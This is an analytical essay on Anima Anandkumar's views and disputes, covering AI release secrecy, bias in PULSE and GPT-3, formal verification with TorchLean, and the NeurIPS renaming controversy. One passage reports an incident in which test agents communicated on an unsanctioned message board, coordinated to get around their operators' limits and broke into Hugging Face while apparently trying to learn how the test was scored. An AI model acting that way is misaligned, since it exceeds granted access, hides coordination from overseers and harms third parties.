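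OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse", as Synced (2020) reports. This is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because misuse was hard to detect. In research by OpenAI's partners at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Automatic detectors were accurate in the low to mid 90s in percentage terms, but OpenAI thought a useful one would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts, a detector that correctly judged 95% of both human and machine posts would flag 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and 49,500 written by people.

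### Does the argument still hold?

The premise about replication is much weaker for the leading models of 2026. A 2024 California State Assembly analysis describes a bill aimed at future models costing at least $100 million in computing to train. That is a thousand times Howard's upper estimate for GPT-2, and far more than a criminal group could spend to rebuild a model from a paper. Rich governments and companies can still catch up, so withholding a model provides only temporary safety.

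High costs also strengthen the premise about poorer researchers. In *The Trinity of AI, Yoga, & Tensors, with Anima Anandkumar* (2022), a Carnegie Council podcast interview, she complained that work on large models was "locked up with big companies", so outside researchers could not study its harms carefully. She supported a US government plan for a shared research resource that would give academics enough computing to build such models openly. The plan would help academics without requiring companies to publish anything dangerous, but academics would still need very large sums to keep up.

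Companies can now also offer different levels of access to a model. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A student can therefore use the model, unlike the full GPT-2 in early 2019, but cannot inspect its weights or study how it behaves with fewer safeguards. Anandkumar's complaint about access still applies to that kind of research, but her claim that restrictions barely hinder attackers is much harder to defend here.

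The suspicion that warnings serve as publicity has also gained some support. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) explains that talk of existential risk may help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. But a profitable warning can still be true. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes people inside the labs who consider the danger real, and critics who see the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing.

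### PULSE and the causes of bias

In her interviews, Anandkumar has said more about bias than about deliberate misuse. The field's most heated argument about the causes of bias began in June 2020 with PULSE, a tool from Duke University that turns a blurred photo of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator from Nvidia, can produce for one that, when shrunk, matches the blurred photo. Many different faces fit, so PULSE can't recover the lost detail. Given a blurred photo of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

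Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data. He wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until her disputed firing later that year, replied that biased datasets do not explain all the harms of machine learning. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) covers the exchange over the next week.

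Some technical evidence weighed against blaming data alone. The artist Mario Klingemann ran his own search on the same StyleGAN model from different random starting points and got more varied faces from the same blurred photo. A news report preserved in the AI Incident Database shows his results. Clark (2020) advises caution because Klingemann's set-up was not identical to PULSE.

A search algorithm can add its own bias to the bias already in the data. The PULSE team later cited a study in which about 73% of artificially generated faces were white and 10% were Black. If a search always returned the most common kind of face, all of its results would be white.

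LeCun then said he had meant only that data caused the bias in this particular case. He listed other possible causes, including a model's architecture, its training objective and the way people deploy it. The two sides still disagreed about responsibility. LeCun thought that engineers building products needed to take more care than researchers. Critics answered that engineers get their methods from researchers, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient.

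Synced, The Gradient and VentureBeat don't mention Anandkumar in their accounts of the dispute. Her connection to it is that she worked at Nvidia, whose researchers had compiled StyleGAN's training photos. In the Carnegie Council interview two years later, she took a position closer to Gebru's than to the one in LeCun's first tweet. Discussing systems that misgendered Black women with high confidence, she blamed both the shortage of their faces in the data and the training objective, which encourages networks to be overconfident.

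### GPT-3 and how to test for bias

GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, also came out in June 2020. OpenAI admitted in its paper that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases", and reported that the model tended to describe women by their appearance, according to Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020). Anandkumar was among those who criticised GPT-3 over bias that year. Another was Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, who objected to a tweet generator built on GPT-3 and suggested that OpenAI had opened access too early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Pesenti that he shared the concern. He said it was a big part of why the company had begun with a limited trial and reviewed apps before they went live, as Synced reports.

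Altman's reply shows a tension between Anandkumar's positions on GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI could review apps because it had kept GPT-3 on its own servers. If it had published the model, anyone could have built a biased product without review. In 2022 she suggested that academics should be able to study large models, and that companies should test their systems and publish the results before launching them at scale. This is a partial solution because it treats research and commercial use separately, but once a company publishes a model, it can't allow research while preventing commercial use.

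She also asked in 2022 whether people would want an AI that works for 99% of the population and is terrible for the other 1%. In *Teaching physics to AI*, a 2024 interview with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, she argued that the right test depends on how the AI is used. Good medical advice should differ between groups with different health problems, she pointed out, while stereotypes do harm in hiring. A single model cannot have the right setting for both, so she thinks developers may have to correct it at the end with extra training for the particular task.

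BiasTestGPT, a tool she helped release, applies this idea. Users choose the social groups and language models to test, then look at how a model behaves across topics. A common bias test swaps different groups into the same sentence and compares the probability the model assigns to each version.

The tool's weakness is that the person who chooses the test may not be the one harmed by the bias. An employer could check a hiring model for gender bias and never think to check for disability bias. The tool alone does not fill this gap, but the regulation and public disclosure that Anandkumar called for in 2022 could.

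### Extinction, regulation and hype

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 and signed by prominent AI scientists, said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In response, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Another response, *Existential Risk?*, a letter in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed doubt about the extinction risk itself.

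Asked about ethics on the ACM ByteCast podcast in August 2023, Anandkumar said it was "much more urgent" now that the public was using models like ChatGPT, and talked about misinformation, bias and toxic output. She did not mention extinction, and her concern about present harms does not show what she thinks about it. She also did not say in that interview, or in those with Carnegie Council and Shaastra, whether she would support a pause in AI development.

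The closest she came was in 2022, when she told Carnegie Council that AI was automating people's biased decisions "at planet scale" and that many of the changes were "potentially irreversible". Her examples were mass data collection, influence on people's behaviour and systems that work less well for some groups. She wanted regulators to set separate rules for each field, with the strictest for areas like health care and transport. She also wanted them to make companies disclose where their systems fail.

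These proposals have a gap, exposed in July 2026 when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to threaten human survival, but hundreds of them had coordinated to get around the limits their operators set. Rules for medical or transport products would not have covered these agents, and disclosure before launch comes too late if the harm happens during testing.

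The break-in also complicates the argument about secrecy. Withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent an accident inside the company that built it. But publishing a model capable of such a break-in would let anyone run agents that could do the same, which makes open release harder to defend than it was for GPT-2.

In 2022, Anandkumar used "hype" to mean exaggerated benefits. She said the incentive is "to hype up" a technology, and that disclosing its failures is the most important starting point. Her *Dædalus* essay falls short of this standard by leaving out FourCastNet's failure on rare storms.

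She has also warned people not to mistake impressive performances for intelligence. In 2022 she gave the example of Boston Dynamics' backflipping robots, which she said followed moves that people had coded by hand. A year later she told ACM ByteCast that the story was "fast changing", because newer robot models could follow combined text and image instructions on tasks they had not specifically trained for.

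She is calm about AI's effect on jobs. In New India Abroad's *Indian American professor Anima Anandkumar on developing AI for new scientific discoveries*, she attributed recent US job losses partly to economic and political causes, and advised workers to become highly skilled with AI tools. She also expected unsolved problems to remain the domain of human experts for some time. In mathematics, that forecast did not hold after September 2026, when AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Two months later, she told a summit in India that consequential breakthroughs would come from scientific discoveries in the next few years, with AI connecting several disciplines, according to Hindustan Times' *Frontier language models, 'autonomous AI scientist', and more* (2026).

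### What TorchLean can prove

Anandkumar's main technical answer to the problem of trust is mathematical proof. She told ACM ByteCast that a few successful tests would not convince anybody to use AI in live surgery, which needs strong guarantees. TorchLean, a 2026 project she discusses on Latent Space, is a step toward such guarantees. It lets researchers write a neural network inside the proof assistant Lean, in the style of the popular programming library PyTorch, and then prove properties of it. Her earlier project LeanDojo instead used a network to help write proofs.

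A toy example shows what a proof adds to testing. Suppose this tiny network sets the pressure $y$ in a pipe from a sensor reading $x$:

$$y = \max(0,\,2x-1) + 2\max(0,\,1-x)$$

The reading always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the pipe bursts if $y$ goes above 1.5. Testing can try only some of the possible readings, but a proof can cover them all by working out the range of each term. The first term lies between 0 and 0.2, and the second between 0.8 and 1.2. So $y$ lies between 0.8 and 1.4, and the pipe is safe for every reading in the range. This method, called interval bound propagation, can pass ranges through a network of many layers in the same way.

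The method overestimates how high $y$ can go. $y$ never exceeds 1.2, because the two terms never peak together. If the pipe burst at 1.3, the network would still be safe, but this proof would fail. The overestimate usually grows from layer to layer, which makes large networks much harder to verify. More precise methods need more computation.

Latent Space suggests using TorchLean for a network that helps control a fusion reactor. A proof would still cover only what researchers had written into it, so it could not show that the sensor was accurate, that engineers had the right limit for the reactor, or that readings would stay within the assumed range.

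Language-model agents are harder to verify, because someone must first state the desired property in mathematics. A limit such as "keep $y$ below 1.5" is easy to state, but nobody has a formula for "do not break into another company's computers" that covers everything an agent might type. TorchLean is therefore far better suited to the controllers and physical simulators that Anandkumar works on than to agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

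## Campaigns and disputes over conduct in machine learning

Anandkumar's best-known campaign was to rename her field's main conference, which used the acronym NIPS until November 2018. The campaign concerned what makes a research community hostile to some of its members. In December 2020 she clashed publicly with Pedro Domingos, a retired University of Washington professor, over ethics review at the same conference. The dispute soon turned to how far researchers may go in criticising a colleague.

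### The case against "NIPS"

The conference's full name is Neural Information Processing Systems. "Nips" is slang for nipples, and also an old slur for Japanese people. In March 2018, professors and students at Johns Hopkins University wrote to the board asking for a new name. The fullest argument came that November from Witten, Fertig and colleagues (2018), in *What’s in a name?*, which Anandkumar co-wrote with Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI. It runs roughly as follows:

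1. Gender harassment, which the US National Academies define as sexist hostility and crude behaviour, directly adds to the difficulties women face in science.
2. The acronym encouraged such behaviour. At the 2017 conference Elon Musk joked about it on stage, people wore lewd T-shirts, and an unofficial event beforehand called itself TITS. Some students said their advisers had sent them links to nips.com, a pornography site.
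3. The name therefore "constituted gender harassment towards women".
4. Changing it would cost little, because researchers would quickly get used to a new one.

The second premise is well supported, since those jokes depended on the acronym. The third is overstated, because harassment is something people do, and the founders who chose the name in 1987 were not harassing anyone. But a change can be justified without that premise, because a name that makes crude jokes easy is worth changing if replacing it takes little effort.

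It is harder to say how much of the hostility came from the name. An academic also made a rape joke on stage in 2017, according to The Register's *Top AI conference NIPS won't change its name amid growing protest*, and that could have happened whatever the conference was called.

### What the survey could settle

The board sent a survey to 23,300 people who had attended in the previous five years, and 2,270 (about 10%) replied. The Register gives the full results, grouped here into three answers:

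| Respondents | For a new name | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (294) | 130 (44%) | 117 (40%) | 47 (16%) |
| Men (1,881) | 530 (28%) | 1,029 (55%) | 322 (17%) |
| Another gender or not stated (95) | 14 (15%) | 72 (76%) | 9 (9%) |
| All (2,270) | 674 (30%) | 1,218 (54%) | 378 (17%) |

In October 2018 the board kept the name, saying that the poll had produced neither a clear consensus nor a well-regarded alternative. Opponents outnumbered supporters by almost two to one in the poll. Synced's *Poll Results Released* (2018) reported that the two groups were almost equal in number, which was true only among women.

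Anandkumar told The Register that most responses came from men, who had not faced harassment, and that a majority should not decide an issue affecting a minority. Terrence Sejnowski, the president of the conference's foundation, said the board had "focused almost exclusively on the responses and comments from female respondents". If so, her complaint about male votes is misplaced, because the women were also split, by a margin of 13 votes that could be due to chance.

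Witten and colleagues have two better objections. One is that the board surveyed only people who had attended, so it missed women who had stayed away because of the name or the culture. The results therefore probably understate support for a change, though nobody knows by how much.

Their other objection is about weights. They argue that a person who feels marginalised should count for much more than one who merely prefers the status quo. The survey figures show how much more would be needed. If each woman who wanted a new name counted as $w$ votes and everyone else as one, a change would win when

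$$130w + 544 > 1218$$

so $w$ must be above 5.2. That might be a reasonable weight for serious harm. But some women felt that the proposed change itself marginalised them. Gizmodo Australia quotes one who said it showed that the board saw her "as a woman first and a scientist second". If women on both sides get the extra weight, the condition becomes

$$130w + 544 > 117w + 1101$$

and $w$ must be above 42. The weighting argument therefore depends on treating the women who objected as having a preference and the women who agreed as having suffered a harm. That may be right for most of them, but the survey did not measure it.

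### The petition and the reversal

Anandkumar started the hashtag #ProtestNIPS and, on 24 October, a petition of the same name, which gathered 2,052 supporters. She reused most of the text from the Johns Hopkins letter and added Daniela Witten's Twitter criticisms of the survey. The petition described a new name as a "powerful symbolic move" to go with other reforms, including a code of conduct with consequences for harassment. Anandkumar also called on Intel to stop using female acrobats as entertainment at conference parties, and petitioned for better monitoring of sexual harassment at her old university, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras.

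Dean signed the petition, as did Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine learning researcher. One sponsor, Recursion Pharma, withdrew its support over the name. On 16 November the board adopted "NeurIPS", which a Stanford doctoral student had proposed. In its email to the community, quoted in Synced's *Name Flip-Flop* (2018), the board said the new acronym had "sprung up organically". That description leaves out the petition, the boycott threats and the lost sponsor. Anandkumar thanked her supporters but called the result a compromise, because she had wanted a clean break with the old name.

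In the same year, the board also introduced a code of conduct, appointed two diversity and inclusion chairs and arranged childcare. Ariel Herbert-Voss, then a doctoral student at Harvard, told The Register that measures like these would make the real difference. Witten and colleagues welcomed the measures but said the board did not have to choose between them and a new name.

Because other things changed at the same time as the name, a later rise in the number of women attending would not show how much the new name had contributed. A better test would compare women's attendance at NeurIPS and at similar conferences whose acronyms were never a problem, before and after 2018. Neither the campaigners nor their critics offered such a comparison, so the effect of the name on women's participation remains unknown.

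### Pinker's objections

In December 2019 the psychologist Steven Pinker reopened the argument on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. Pinker, in *NIPS vs. NeurIPS*, was answering a computer science professor who had told him that his tweets on the subject did harm. He supported strong measures against harassment but gave several reasons for keeping the name:

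- "Nip" is not a sexual word. He offered his authority as chair of the usage panel of the American Heritage Dictionary.
- The idea of nipples is not sexist in any case, and treating it as sexist adopts the male view of women's bodies that many feminists reject.
- If people make insulting puns, the conference should condemn those people and leave an innocent sound alone.
- Protecting women from a pun is itself insulting to them, and makes universities look foolish to the public.

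The claim about the word is the weakest. The computer scientist Daniel Spielman replied that he had thought of the slang the first time he heard the acronym, and that his wife had the same reaction to his conference mug. The claim that the change insults women has better support, since two in five of the women surveyed opposed a new name. The mathematician Gil Kalai answered that women's views should count for more on what insults women, which is a sensible principle but doesn't settle a question on which women disagree.

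Pinker's best point is that the people who make the jokes are to blame. Punishing them targets the actual misconduct, but it usually requires somebody to complain. Witten and colleagues reported that some students were afraid even to support the new name openly, in case their advisers retaliated. A new acronym removes one easy joke without requiring any student to accuse a professor, but it does nothing about worse behaviour. Barak Pearlmutter, who had attended every year from the first conference until the early 2000s, wrote that the horror stories he knew of had nothing to do with the name and were about men who ignored a clear refusal.

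Pearlmutter supported the change anyway because searches for the conference returned pornography and platforms such as Twitter sometimes flagged or hid posts that mentioned it. Aaronson said this was the first argument for renaming that made complete sense to him.

Aaronson took no firm position on whether the change was a good idea, and said he was "totally fine" with the new name. He objected to people calling those who disagreed misogynists, which he said one leader of the movement was still doing. He also said that researchers had emailed to thank him for airing views they could not voice without risking their careers. Both sides reported having frightened supporters, most of whom they did not name.

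Anandkumar replied in the comments that sexual harassment "starts with juvenile jokes", and that Pinker had set trolls on her and other women in the movement. She said she had received gun threats and feared for her life. Aaronson answered that she could not assume a link between puns and harassment, because that link was in dispute. He also wrote that she had called Pinker a "horrible racist and sexist person", and accused her of treating disagreement as assault. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, defended the new name by pointing to incidents at the conference and how little the change would require, but said that opposing it did not make anyone "anti women".

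Anandkumar remained interested in diversity in AI research after the campaign, and it was a main topic of her 2022 interview with Carnegie Council.

### Gebru's departure from Google

On 2 December 2020, Google ended Timnit Gebru's time as co-lead of its ethical AI team. According to WIRED (2021), her managers had wanted her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove its links to Google. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Dean said she had resigned and that the paper had not met the company's bar for publication. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that by 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them at Google, had signed a letter supporting her.

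Dean had been Anandkumar's ally and co-author in the campaign over the conference name. Her clash with Domingos that month soon expanded to include Gebru's case, but news reports of the clash do not quote Anandkumar on Gebru's firing.

### Should a conference judge the ethics of a paper?

For 2020, NeurIPS had begun requiring most authors to include a statement on the "broader impacts" of their work on society, and an ethics board could review papers that raised concerns. The organisers said they might reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", including for "methods, applications, or data that create or reinforce unfair bias".

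Domingos objected on Twitter in early December. He asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias in these reviews, and since when scientific conferences had policed the perceived ethics of technical papers. He later said that NeurIPS was unusual in requiring impact statements, according to The Spectator Australia.

His worry about ideology has some force, because researchers disagree about what counts as unfair. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 from the first group and 20 from the second would repay. An algorithm that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those 70 people, so it would approve the first group two and a half times as often as the second. One reviewer might consider the algorithm accurate, while another could call it unfairly biased and try to block the paper under the NeurIPS rule.

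His question about what business a conference has with ethics is easier to answer. Medical journals have long rejected studies that mistreat their subjects, and a conference can likewise refuse data that researchers obtained by abusing people. The NeurIPS rule also covered applications, which requires reviewers to predict how other people will use a method, and they are much less likely to agree on that.

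Several people argued for review. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, said that ethical assessment has its own rigorous methods, which critics like Domingos lacked the skills to judge. The heads of Domingos's old department, the Allen School, wrote that the potential for harm does not necessarily cancel the value of research, but that no researcher should be excused from considering it. This position supports asking authors to think about consequences more than it supports rejecting their papers.

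Domingos (2020) took a more extreme position in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*, describing algorithms as "mathematically incapable of bias". That is wrong in the sense that matters here, because algorithms pick up bias from their training data, as LeCun had said in the PULSE dispute that June. Nathan Colaner, who taught AI ethics at Seattle University, told GeekWire that there was no legitimate debate about whether algorithms are neutral, but he thought it was still an open question whether their bias is worse than the bias of the people they replace.

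### The dispute with Domingos

The argument on Twitter soon moved from ethics review to the renaming. Domingos called the change "a terrible idea" and said Anandkumar had bullied the board into it, according to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* (2021). Anandkumar said the community needed to get rid of extremists like him in order to thrive.

She then published a list of names. The Verge calls it a "block list" that included people who had liked Domingos's posts, and quotes her stated aim, to "establish accountability on social media". Domingos calls it a list of people she wanted to see cancelled, and says many of them were junior researchers who had only followed him or liked one of his tweets. Some people on the list complained that she had included them unfairly.

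Domingos, meanwhile, tweeted that Gebru had created "a toxic environment within Google AI" and that Google had not fired her. Katherine Heller, the conference's diversity and inclusion chair, told him he was violating its code of conduct. The Allen School's leaders objected "in the strongest possible terms" to his use of the word "deranged" and asked him to make clear that he spoke only for himself. One of them, Ed Lazowska, added that Domingos was within his rights to tweet. Domingos accused the school of "cowering before the Twitter mob".

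He also announced that he was contacting Anandkumar's employer, Nvidia, about what he called her "disgraceful behavior". She deleted the list. By Tuesday of the following week her Twitter account was gone, and the next day she published an apology on her blog. GeekWire quotes her as saying she had left Twitter "in the interest of my safety and to reduce anxiety for my loved ones".

Domingos gave his version in a 2021 Quillette essay, *Beating Back Cancel Culture*. He does not name Anandkumar, but refers to a Caltech academic who was also a research director at a major technology company. He writes that she called him a "shameful bigot" and "a full on misogynist and racist", urged NeurIPS to ban him, and urged his department to expel him. He says he has no doubt that an ultimatum from her employer led to the apology, but offers no evidence of an ultimatum.

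Calling a colleague an extremist is harsh, but he can respond. The list was worse, whatever one calls it. Many of the people on it had done no more than press a button, and some might one day want to work at the company where Anandkumar led a research group. She could have blocked them privately if she had only wanted to stop reading their posts.

Domingos's appeal to Anandkumar's employer raises a similar problem. In the same essay he complains that activists try to get their opponents disciplined or fired, then recommends turning "their weapons against them". He sees no inconsistency because, he says, they punish opinions while he was trying to stop bullying. That is a good distinction, and an employer has some reason to care if a research director publishes lists of junior researchers. But Anandkumar's side could say the same about him, since the Allen School's complaint was also about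 belittling people. Allowing people to pressure employers only over bullying offers little protection when each side thinks the other is the bully.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that considering the ethical impact of AI research was "absolutely essential", but that it was hard to argue with what Domingos had observed about online attacks. Domingos reported no formal professional consequences. His essay advises anyone in his position never to apologise.
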